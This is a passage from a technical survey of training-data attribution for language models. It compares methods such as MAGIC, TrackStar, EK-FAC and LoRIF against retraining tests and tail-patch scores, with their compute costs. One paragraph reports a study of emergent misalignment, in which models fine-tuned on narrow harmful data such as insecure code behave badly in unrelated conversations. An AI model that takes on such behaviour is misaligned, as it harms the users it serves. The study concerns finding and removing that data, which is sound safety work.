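With the least storage, LoRIF, LoGRA and TrackStar score too closely to rank, although LoRIF needs about a ninth of the space the others use. With the most storage, LoGRA clearly outscores TrackStar. The amount of detail a method can keep therefore affects its LDS more than the choice between these methods. LoRIF matched EK-FAC's LDS of 0.39 when Li and colleagues skipped one of LoRIF's compression steps, but it then needed about 2,300 GiB for a corpus of only 119 million tokens.

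Storage matters for larger models because their gradients are bigger and there are more training examples to store. In the GPT-2 comparison, LoGRA keeps up to about 37,000 numbers per example for a single layer with the most storage, and up to about 2,300 with the least. In Li and colleagues' experiment with the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, it kept up to about 2,750, which took 1,639 GiB for 2.2 million examples. The large-model experiment therefore resembles the GPT-2 setting with the least storage, where the methods nearly tied. A developer who picked LoGRA over TrackStar because of their GPT-2 scores of 0.31 and 0.26 might find no such advantage at 7 billion weights.

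Li and colleagues compared some of the methods on the larger model without retraining. They used the tail-patch score, which is the rise in the probability of a target text after one extra training step on the examples a method ranked highest. Representation similarity scored 0.14%, the gradient dot product 0.41% and LoGRA 0.55%. LoRIF scored 0.50% with a twentieth of LoGRA's storage and 0.99% with about two fifths of it. The first three methods rank in the same order as on GPT-2 small, and LoRIF is again ahead when it can keep more detail.

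The gap between LoGRA and the gradient dot product was much narrower at 7 billion weights, though. LoGRA's tail-patch score there was only a third higher than the dot product's, while its LDS on GPT-2 small was more than five times as high. The larger model, the stronger compression or the different test could explain the change. Li and colleagues found that the two tests mostly agree on GPT-2 small, but that may not hold at 7 billion weights. They left EK-FAC and TrackStar out of the larger experiment, so it doesn't show whether the method with the highest LDS on GPT-2 small keeps its lead. At 70 billion weights they compared only LoRIF and LoGRA, and LoRIF was again ahead. For both large models, attribution covered only the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

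One measurement suggests that LoRIF's approximations don't get worse as models grow. The method replaces each compressed gradient with a simpler one that takes less space. In the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, the simplest version preserved 38% of the gradient's squared size for GPT-2 small, 39% for the 7-billion-weight model and 74% for the 70-billion-weight one. Li and colleagues don't attribute the last figure to size alone, because the models also differ in design and data. The measurement also covers only one source of error. It doesn't show whether the small weight changes that influence functions assume still describe retraining well in a larger model.

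Chang and colleagues tested some of the same methods on a language model with 8 billion weights, measuring how well each method found training passages that state a given fact. TrackStar had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.365, compared with 0.290 for a variant based on LoGRA's approach and 0.064 for the plain gradient dot product. In Li and colleagues' LDS comparison, LoGRA did better than TrackStar. The reversal can't be attributed to model size, because the two teams used different tests, data and implementations, and TrackStar is Chang and colleagues' own method. In both comparisons, correcting the gradients before comparing them worked better than a plain dot product, which is probably the safest conclusion to carry over to large models.

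TRAK did far worse in Chang and colleagues' test, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.001. This is a problem for the evidence on proxies, because Khaddaj and colleagues and Zhang, Deng and colleagues used only TRAK to show that scores from a smaller model can predict a larger one. Khaddaj and colleagues modified TRAK and averaged several models, which may have helped their language-model selections. The proxy experiments still need to be repeated with a method that works better on language models, such as EK-FAC.

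A well-funded laboratory could test directly whether the ranking of attribution methods holds as models get larger. It would grade the same methods on GPT-2 small and on the 760-million-weight model of Khaddaj and colleagues, storing the same share of each gradient for both. That would cover a sixfold increase in size, though the larger model is still far smaller than those that developers deploy. Training the larger model once takes about $7\times10^{19}$ operations, so the 250 full runs of the subset test would take $1.7\times10^{22}$. At Olmo 3's price per operation, those runs would cost about \$41,000, and perhaps several times more on less efficient hardware. Computing the attribution scores would add to that cost.

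## Retraining only the fine-tuning stage

Developers who can't afford to repeat pretraining can often afford to repeat fine-tuning, which continues training from the pretrained weights on a much smaller collection of text, such as instructions paired with good answers. To run the subset test on this stage, an experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same pretrained weights on each of many random subsets of the fine-tuning data. The LDS and leave-one-out effects then work as before, but cover only the fine-tuning examples.

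Retraining only the fine-tuning stage is the right experiment for some questions. If a model began giving dangerous medical advice only after fine-tuning, repeating that stage directly tests which fine-tuning examples were responsible. Retraining this stage becomes a substitute for full retraining when researchers use the results to decide which attribution method to trust on pretraining data.

### The cost of a hundred fine-tunings

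In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, on four collections of instructions and answers. The collections hold about 271,000 examples and, going by their average lengths, about 87.5 million tokens. Fine-tuning a hundred times, with one pass over the data each time, would process about 8.75 billion tokens. For a given model, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so the two stages can be compared using the token counts of published pretraining runs. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.6 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens. The other two runs in the table are Olmo 3 and the largest run in *LinMix*.

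| Pretraining run | Tokens | Compute for 100 fine-tunings, as a share of that run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion weights | 50 billion | 17.5% |
| 4 billion weights | 80 billion | 11% |
| 32 billion weights (Olmo 3) | 6.1 trillion | 0.14% |

Pretraining the 4-billion-weight model took 1,700 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning it a hundred times would take about 190 GPU-hours and cost a few hundred dollars, while running the subset test on its pretraining data would take 425,000 GPU-hours.

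Many developers reduce the burden further with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each layer, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. Each training step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards, so LoRA saves only part of the compute. The larger saving is in storage, because developers keep one copy of the large model and a small file of corrections for each run.

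### Differentiating through a whole training run

Retraining shows how well attribution scores predict, but the scores have to come from somewhere. MAGIC, the method Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, computes them by differentiating through the training run itself. It relies on reweighting: the loss of each training example $i$ counts with weight $w_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is removed. If the experimenter fixes the seed, the output on a query is an ordinary function $f(w)$. MAGIC computes the slope of this function for each example and extrapolates along a straight line:

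$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1).$$

A toy model with a single weight shows what the slopes measure. The weight starts at 0, and its final value is the model's output. The first training step uses example A, which pulls the weight towards 1, and the second uses example B, which pulls it towards 2. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way to its target, so it goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.29. Example B moved the weight by 0.19, so its slope is 0.19. Example A moved it by 0.1, but the second step shrank that contribution by a tenth, so A's slope is 0.09.

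| Removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| B | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| A and B | −0.28 | −0.29 |

The prediction for removing both is slightly wrong because B's pull depends on where A left the weight. A real run contains thousands of steps and millions of such dependencies. MAGIC handles them by working backwards from the end of training:

1. It computes how sensitive the query's loss is to the final weights.
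2. It reloads the weights and the batch from the previous step, works out how much each example in that batch affected the output through that step, and adds this to the example's score.
3. It computes how sensitive the output is to the weights before that step, and repeats until it reaches the beginning.

Saving the weights at every step would take a huge amount of disk space, so the algorithm keeps a few checkpoints and reruns short stretches of training to recover the weights in between.

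Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on two language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 Wikipedia sequences and predicted its loss on 50 test sequences. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on the instruction data and predicted its loss on 32 exam questions. When they removed random sets of 1% of the examples, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97 on Gemma-2B, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On GPT-2, MAGIC's LDS was close to 1, and neither TRAK nor EK-FAC exceeded about 0.4. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the change in loss, which the LDS doesn't measure. Quirke and colleagues' measurement of 0.98 independently confirms the GPT-2 result.

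These scores are not comparable with the 0.39 that EK-FAC reached when tested on random halves of the data. Removing only 1% of the data keeps the model close to the point where MAGIC measured its slopes, and MAGIC's LDS was lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20%. They also fixed the seed, which eliminates seed noise but means MAGIC predicts one particular run rather than the average over seeds.

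MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. Scoring 50 queries takes as much compute as 150 to 250 fine-tunings, so MAGIC can easily use more compute than the retraining test used to evaluate it. TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computation once, so each further query takes little extra compute.

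Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to handle many queries with fewer backward passes. One pass can measure any weighted combination of queries, so they chose the most informative combinations and estimated the individual scores from them. They fine-tuned a model of 92 million weights on 2,048 passages of children's stories and evaluated the scores against 300 retrained models. For 500 queries, 500 separate passes gave an LDS of 0.995, 100 well-chosen combinations gave 0.55, and 50 gave 0.39. Using the 50 passes on 50 individual queries gave 0.27. With 50 passes, combining queries therefore works better than measuring them individually, but it still loses most of MAGIC's accuracy.

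MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a small and steady effect on the slopes. Standard training often isn't smooth. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and when that average is close to zero, the slopes explode. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant under the root, which Quirke and colleagues call sensitive. When training still isn't smooth enough, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and starting from the result. MAGIC then doesn't measure the effect of the data used in those early steps. Fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because it starts from a trained model.

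### Sources of error in trajectory estimates

MAGIC belongs to a family of methods that follow an example's effect along the training run, known as its trajectory. Others save compute by approximating the steps, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They remove an example from the batch of a single step $t^*$, carry on with all the later batches unchanged, and record the change in the loss on a query. The standard estimate of that change is

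$$\eta_{t^*}\; g_q^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta_t H_t\big)\Big]\,g_m ,$$

where $g_m$ is the example's gradient at step $t^*$, $g_q$ the query's gradient at the end of training, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, $H_t$ the curvature of the loss on the batch at step $t$, and $T$ the number of steps. Each factor in the product describes how one later step shrinks or redirects the example's effect. In the toy model, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, which gives the factor of 0.9 that reduced A's contribution.

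The formula assumes plain gradient descent, in which every weight moves by the learning rate times its gradient. Most developers train with AdamW, a variant of Adam whose updates also depend on past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the estimate for AdamW and compared both estimates with retraining. For each setting below, they chose 50 examples at random and retrained once without each example. The scores are rank correlations between the estimated and measured effects.

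| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the wrong optimizer's formula about halved the correlation in all four settings. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each step as linear. It grows with the learning rate, because the linear approximation is less accurate for larger steps. It also grows with the number of steps left after the example appears, because the errors add up. On small image classifiers, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in the last few batches almost perfectly but did much worse on earlier ones. Random differences between runs of the same program, such as those from rounding, had little effect.

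This pattern is a reason to doubt good scores from gentle fine-tuning. The Llama model trained for 64 steps, on 512 examples in batches of eight. Its learning rate was set to rise over the first 100 steps, so it never reached even the tiny value in the table. An estimate can do well on such a run because the model hardly changed.

Deng and colleagues leave MAGIC for future work. MAGIC uses the actual optimizer and exact slopes, which removes some of the errors they found. Their estimates also approximate the curvature and, for the language models, use only random selections of the weights, which may explain part of the weak Llama results. MAGIC still extrapolates along a straight line, so a high learning rate or a long run could make it less accurate too.

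### Changing one property of the corpus at a time

A fine-tuning corpus can be built from scratch, so an experimenter can control which texts a model learns something from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* to investigate why benchmarks of attribution methods contradict one another. BM25, a word-matching formula, beat influence functions in some published tests and lost to them in others. In *DATE-LM*, for example, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) paraphrased training texts so that they no longer shared words with the query, which removes BM25's advantage. But the benchmarks also differed in their corpora, queries and tasks, so it was unclear which difference caused the conflicting results.

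Yu and colleagues taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns a particular value. In the other, it learned arbitrary rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a certain queue. The queries used a format that never appeared in the training documents. The researchers varied the number of documents stating each fact, the number of facts, and whether the corpus contained distractors, which look like the query but concern an irrelevant function. They fine-tuned the model on each version of the corpus with LoRA, using three random seeds. They graded each method by recall@$k$, with $k$ set to the number of documents that state the fact.

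On the function task, repeating each fact in more documents reversed the ranking of TRAK and EK-FAC. With one document per fact, TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC to 0.45. Two benchmarks that differ only in how often they repeat each fact could therefore rank the methods differently. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to zero and lowered EK-FAC's, while the number of facts mattered much less. On the sorting task, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, because the function names and the rules' key words appear in both the query and the right documents. The experiments didn't remove those shared words, so they don't show whether word overlap explains BM25's mixed record elsewhere.

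The researchers traced the poor scores to how gradient methods weight the tokens in a document. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, equals $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the fine-tuned model has learned a fact well enough to give the answer token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient for that token is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. For an uninformative token with a probability of 0.2, it is four fifths. The token that states the fact therefore contributes very little to the document's score, and averaging over the whole document reduces its contribution further.

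Switching to log-odds gradients and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one setting with distractors, recall for the gradient dot product rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

They also tested the changes on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark for tracing facts, by removing the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, accuracy on the facts fell by 40% with TRAK's log-odds ranking, against 8% with its original one. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Choosing the top tokens had been crucial on the invented facts, but here it changed the drop by at most six points in either direction.

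Recall on the invented facts doesn't measure leave-one-out effects. For full recall, a method must rank all 50 documents that state a fact at the top, although removing any one of them would probably have almost no effect because the other 49 state the same fact.

### Fine-tuning tests on small and large models

The retraining tests tend to get weaker as the models get larger, even though fine-tuning is cheap compared with pretraining.

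| Model | Test |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 100 runs on random halves of the data |
| GPT-2-style model, 92 million (Chen and colleagues) | 300 runs with 1% or 5% removed |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion (Deng and colleagues) | 50 runs, each without one example |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion (Yu and colleagues) | Three seeds per corpus, with known sources |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, and Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Retraining after removing the top-ranked data |

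The Pythia test comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which reports an LDS of 0.11 for its own method. That was the best score from a wide search over the method's settings, and it depended heavily on them. Developers who can't retrain their model can't run such a search on it, so they would have to use settings from a smaller model without knowing whether they still work.

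In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion weights on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, then ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores and retrained. A separate language model rated the results from 0 to 100 for traits such as evil. Removing the top-ranked data lowered this rating substantially in every setting. Their best method replaces the query with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the trait. A much simpler method, which compares the training texts' activations with that direction, ran about 20 times faster than influence functions and often did about as well. The experiment shows that the methods can find harmful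 data, but it is weak evidence of how well they order the examples in the middle of the ranking.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

An attribution method can look better on fine-tuning data than it would on pretraining data, because the task is easier. One example among 512 makes up a far larger share of the training data than one document among billions. The runs are short, so errors have less time to accumulate. Fine-tuning data may also be less repetitive than web text, so removing an example is more likely to have an effect. TRAK collapsed as the number of copies grew, which suggests that repetition could matter a lot.

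The difference could also go the other way. If a fine-tuning text states something the model already learned in pretraining, removing it may change nothing, even though similar texts were important during pretraining. LoRA adds another difference because it restricts how fine-tuning can change the model. All the tests above on language models with two billion or more weights used LoRA.

Chen and colleagues also ran their test on an image classifier trained from scratch. There, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed, while on the fine-tuned language model it was above 0.99 in both cases. This fits the idea that fine-tuning is more linear, but the two experiments also used different data, architectures and optimizers.

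*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al., 2026) is the closest test on language models. It applies MAGIC to models of 86 and 152 million weights trained from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. Over the full run of the smaller model, the slopes grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the method worked backwards. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% per step multiplies them by about $10^{53}$, far more than standard 32-bit arithmetic can store. Nearly 45% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the size of the slopes fixed the overflow, but the predictions were still poor, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each LDS was computed from only 12 subsets, too few to distinguish a useless method from a mediocre one but enough to rule out an LDS near the 0.98 from fine-tuning.

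MAGIC worked well on short stretches of the same kind of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, from before it could solve the test problems to when it solved most of them, and trained each for another 100 steps on new data. They retrained 48 times per stretch, removing a different random 1% of the data each time. The LDS was at least 0.99 for three stretches and 0.86 for the one in which the model began to solve the problems. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, though the smaller batches in those runs may have contributed. Quirke and colleagues' successful GPT-2 runs lasted about 290 steps, judging by their settings, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Still, the results suggest that the length of a run matters more than whether it is called pretraining or fine-tuning.

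Scores that were accurate for one stretch of training didn't apply to another run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlations between rankings of the same blocks of text were between −0.01 and 0.09. A developer couldn't use the scores to choose individual documents for the next model. Patterns across types of data were much more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were more than twice as common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the corpus. When the researchers removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random.

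No published study seems to rank the same attribution methods against retraining at both stages for one language model. Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC only with a gradient dot product at a single checkpoint, because TrackStar and SOURCE exceeded their compute budget. The dot product had an LDS near zero on short stretches. *DATE-LM* includes separate tasks for choosing pretraining and fine-tuning data, and finds no method that is best across all its tasks. But neither of those two tasks includes EK-FAC, and the pretraining task trains for only 200 steps from an existing checkpoint, so it resembles a short fine-tuning run.

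Compute doesn't explain the gap. By the rule used earlier, training an 86-million-weight model on a billion tokens takes about $5\times10^{17}$ operations, so the 250 full runs of the subset test would take around 150 GPU-hours, or perhaps several times that because the model is so small. The available evidence covers only one pair of methods. EK-FAC scored above TrackStar both in Quirke and colleagues' fine-tuning test and in the test by Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on about 50 times as much text.

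## Training the finished model for a few more steps

Repeating only the fine-tuning stage doesn't show how pretraining documents affected a model, though the model learns much of what it knows from them. A developer who can't repeat pretraining can instead load the finished weights, train them a little further on chosen texts, and measure what changes. Researchers call this a warm start, and its shortest version takes a single step.

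### The tail-patch score

Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score to evaluate attribution methods because they couldn't retrain their language model on subsets of its data. The score measures how the model changes when it is trained once more on the texts that a method ranked highest.

1. The attribution method ranks the candidate texts for a query, and the experimenter keeps the top ten.
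2. The experimenter loads the final checkpoint and records the probability it gives to the target text after the prompt.
3. The model takes one training step on the first of the ten texts alone, with the same settings as in pretraining, and the experimenter records the probability again.
4. The experimenter returns to the final checkpoint and does the same with each of the other nine texts.
5. The score is the average of the ten changes, averaged again over all queries.

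Suppose the prompt asks which country Carleton College is in, and the model gives "USA" a probability of 30%. Separate training steps on three retrieved texts move it to 31.5%, 30.3% and 29.7%. The changes are +1.5, +0.3 and −0.3 percentage points, so the score for this query is their average, +0.5.

Chang and colleagues graded each method on 5,415 queries, which took 54,150 training steps. Each step used at most 2,048 tokens, so grading a method took at most 111 million tokens of training. That is about 0.035% of the model's original training, which was two passes over 160 billion tokens. The subset test would take 250 full training runs.

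The tail-patch step differs from a pretraining step, though, because it uses only one passage instead of a batch of 1,024. The passage therefore affects the weights far more than it did during pretraining.

### Results for a model with eight billion weights

Chang and colleagues trained their model on English C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. Their queries were prompts about simple facts, such as the country a college is in or the city where a person died. The model completed 32.4% of a larger set of such prompts correctly. For each query they searched two pools of text. The first contained 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, labelled with the facts they state. The second was the whole training corpus, and a separate language model judged whether a passage stated the fact.

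"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares its own method, TrackStar, with BM25 and Gecko, two search tools that ignore the model being explained. Gecko compares numerical summaries of what texts mean. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is higher when the first text that states the fact ranks nearer the top. The tail-patch scores are in percentage points.

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
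|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | +0.35 | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | | +0.52 | | |

The search tools were much more reliable at finding texts that state the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. Even a step on sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it less than a step on TrackStar's texts, though a program assigned those labels and some are wrong. The result held when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts in two other ways.

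Some of the passages TrackStar chose suggest why. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage for this prompt is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second is a one-line comment thanking someone for posting a song whose title contains "Addis Ababa". Training on either passage could plausibly make "Addis Ababa" more likely after any text that contains an Ethiopian name. The tail-patch score doesn't distinguish this from learning the fact, because it measures only the target's probability after one prompt. A developer could tell the two apart by also checking whether "Addis Ababa" became more likely after prompts about other Ethiopians.

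The Wikipedia sentences were collected separately from the training corpus, though the corpus may contain copies of some of them. The test therefore works equally well for texts the model has never seen, so a high score doesn't prove that the text contributed to the finished model.

The score also depends on choices that have little to do with the attribution method. On the Wikipedia pool, TrackStar scored +1.90 when Chang and colleagues counted only the top text for each query and +0.90 when they counted the top ten. It scored +0.69 on facts the model already completed correctly and +1.42 on facts the model got wrong.

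The second difference arises partly because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1. If a training step raises the log-odds of a one-token answer by 0.1, the answer's probability rises by 2.5 percentage points if it was 50%, but by only 0.2 points if it was 98% or 2%. The same attribution method can therefore get different scores on two models just because one gives its answers probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

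### Variants of the recipe

Li and colleagues used a modified tail-patch score for Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights and Apertus with 70 billion. They put all the top-ranked examples for a query into one batch and took a single step, which saves many steps. They set the learning rate by hand, because the original settings were meant for very large batches on thousands of GPUs, and looked for values that changed the weights noticeably without badly damaging the model. They settled on a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch of 8 for Olmo, and $3\times10^{-6}$ and a batch of 48 for Apertus.

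LoGRA scored 0.55% on Olmo and 0.18% on Apertus, the larger model. We can learn almost nothing about how LoGRA scales from this difference, because the learning rate for Apertus was also about three times lower, and for a small step the change in probability is roughly proportional to the learning rate. The batch sizes, models and data differed too. Comparisons between methods on the same model are safer, because every method gets the same step. On Apertus, LoRIF scored 0.26% with under a fifth of LoGRA's storage and 0.39% with about three quarters of it.

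Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, changed the score. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch and explained text that the models had written. Like Li and colleagues, they took one step on all the top examples together. They divided the change in the text's probability by its original probability and ignored the sign, so an example that halves the text's probability counts as much as one that raises it by half.

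| Study | Texts in one step | Target | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 1, repeated for the top 10 | Short factual answer | Change in probability |
| Li and colleagues | 8 or 48 | The model's response to a question | Change in probability |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 1 to 20 | Sentence or passage written by the model | Size of the change relative to the original probability |

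Ignoring the sign of the change in probability lets random disturbance count as influence. For a model trained on books from Project Gutenberg, a training step on randomly chosen examples changed the probability of the generated text by 43% to 54%, depending on how many examples Berdoz and colleagues used. TrackStar's examples changed it by 51% to 62%, so random examples would have produced most of TrackStar's apparent effect.

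The variants rank TrackStar and BM25 in opposite orders. In the 8-billion-weight model, TrackStar's texts had more than twice the effect of BM25's. In Berdoz and colleagues' model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, BM25 scored between 57% and 159%, while TrackStar scored between 4% and 10%, close to the 2% to 9% for random examples. The reversal could come from the size of the model, the longer targets, the new score or a different implementation of TrackStar, but these all changed at once, so their effects can't be separated.

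### Checks against retraining

Li and colleagues checked the tail-patch score on GPT-2 small, where they could also compute the LDS by retraining. They plotted the two scores against each other for a range of methods and settings. The points lie close to a straight line, except those for representation similarity. They conclude that the tail-patch score can stand in for the LDS on models for which retraining on subsets is impractical.

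The plot is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because many of its points are the same method with more or less compression of the gradients. Heavy compression lowers a method's scores on both tests, so part of the agreement comes from separating good and bad versions of one method, which is easier than telling two good methods apart. Only representation similarity breaks the pattern, and it is the only kind of method in the plot that doesn't use gradients. Li and colleagues suspect that it fails to pick out the examples that would change the weights most in a training step. If so, the tail-patch score may be unreliable for search tools like BM25, for which Chang and colleagues reported it.

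Another experiment on GPT-2 small gives some reason for caution about large gaps in the score. In a removal test on ten queries, Li and colleagues couldn't separate LoRIF from LoGRA when they removed 128 examples. They also tested larger removals, and the table gives the rise in perplexity.

| Share of the corpus removed | Rise with LoRIF's ranking | Rise with LoGRA's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.87 | 2.77 |
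| 10% | 7.87 | 7.63 |
| 25% | 13.11 | 12.71 |

LoRIF's ranking did slightly more damage at each size, though only the gap at 25% is clearly larger than the uncertainty from having just ten queries. On Olmo, LoRIF's best tail-patch score was 1.8 times LoGRA's. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and the methods' settings differ. But a tail-patch score 1.8 times as high doesn't imply that removing the data would have 1.8 times the effect.

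Berdoz and colleagues compared their variant, DABGO, with retraining from scratch. DABGO trains the finished model for ten steps to make the generated text more likely and, in a separate run from the same starting point, for ten steps to make it less likely. It ranks each training example by how much its loss differs between the two resulting models. The method assumes that if training on example A affects text B, then training on B should affect A.

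For the check they used the Gutenberg model, which was trained on 2 million tokens. For each of four generated texts, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 training examples (0.1%, 0.3% or 0.6% of the training set) that DABGO, BM25, TrackStar or Gecko ranked highest. They then retrained with the same settings and measured the loss on the generated text. Removing DABGO's examples raised the loss the most at all three sizes. DABGO also had the highest tail-patch score for 20 examples, at 471%, compared with 259% for Gecko, 104% for BM25 and 61% for TrackStar.

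The two tests therefore agree on the winner, but with four texts and no mention of repeated seeds, they can't establish much about the order of the others. Berdoz and colleagues cut the books into blocks of 256 tokens that overlap by half, so nearly every passage appears in two blocks. Removing one block leaves its first half in the block before and its second half in the block after. If a method ranks neighbouring blocks together, the whole passage is removed, which could give that method an advantage that has little to do with finding the most influential text.

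DABGO also resembles the test used to evaluate it, because both take a few training steps from the finished model and ignore the direction of the change. This increases the importance of the retraining check, which shares neither feature.

### What a single step measures

The tail-patch score depends only on the examples at the top of a ranking. A method that finds the ten most influential texts and orders the other 365 million at random would get an excellent tail-patch score and an LDS near zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and take the agreement on GPT-2 small as a sign that methods which rank all the examples well also rank the top ones well, but this doesn't imply that methods which rank the top examples well also rank the rest well. A good tail-patch score may be enough for a developer who wants to read a handful of documents, but not for one who plans to delete a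 tenth of the corpus. The usual score also ignores the texts that a method ranks lowest, which should make the target less likely.

The test also adds data, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes it. If the model already gives an answer a probability of 99%, one more document that states it can hardly raise the probability, even though the documents from which the model learned the answer may have been essential. Chang and colleagues found signs of this problem in the rankings. For the most common facts, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact less often than they did for facts of moderate frequency. The researchers suggest that the model learned common facts early in training, so their gradients had become small by the end.

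Matlin and colleagues also distinguish what data contributed in the past from what it would contribute next. They say the value of a data change depends on the checkpoint, the mixture of the remaining training data and the amount of training left. The tail-patch score measures this value only at the final checkpoint, with one training step left.

A third objection comes from the mathematics of a training step. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example, $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on the target text and $\eta$ the learning rate. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta g_m$. If the step is small, the log-probability of the target changes by

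$$\log p_q(\theta-\eta g_m)-\log p_q(\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\, g_q^{\top}g_m .$$

The right-hand side is the gradient dot product times a constant. Under these assumptions, the dot product predicts the outcome of the tail-patch test exactly, so no method could choose better texts for that test, and a curvature correction could only make the choice worse. But on the LDS, adding the curvature correction turns a poor method into a decent one.

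The published scores support part of this objection. LoGRA scored about five times as high as the dot product on the LDS for GPT-2 small (0.31 against 0.06), but only about a third higher on the tail-patch score for Olmo (0.55% against 0.41%). The models and settings differ, but Chang and colleagues found a similarly modest gain on a quite different model. In their Wikipedia test, after they had scaled all gradients to the same length, adding a curvature correction like LoGRA's raised the tail-patch score from 0.65 to 0.85, again by about a third. The correction may improve the LDS more because removing half the data changes the model much more than one training step does.

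The dot product doesn't score best, although the simple formula predicts that it should. Chang and colleagues used Adafactor, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update, and their step was probably too large for the approximation. The compressed gradients also add noise. Scaling the gradients to the same length raised the score from 0.35 to 0.65. This surprised them, because scaling lowers the rank of passages with large gradients, which should move the model most. They conclude that scaling removes noise from the ranking. The optimizer may be part of the reason, because Adafactor normally limits the size of an update, so a passage with a huge gradient doesn't shift the weights in proportion.

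The effect of a step may also fade with further training. Speck and Shepard could detect the effect of a single passage fifty steps after GPT-2 small trained on it, but not at the end of the run. The tail-patch test measures the effect immediately after the step, when it is probably strongest. A more demanding test would continue ordinary training after the step, alongside a copy of the model that skipped the step, and compare the two later.

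With Chang and colleagues' batch of 1,024 sequences, fifty ordinary steps take about 105 million tokens. Running them after each of the 54,150 steps would take 5.7 trillion tokens, about 18 times as many as pretraining. Ten queries would take about 3% of the pretraining tokens, which a well-funded developer could afford. Even then, each comparison would need several texts or seeds because of the drift that Speck and Shepard observed between twins.

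### Further training as the reference

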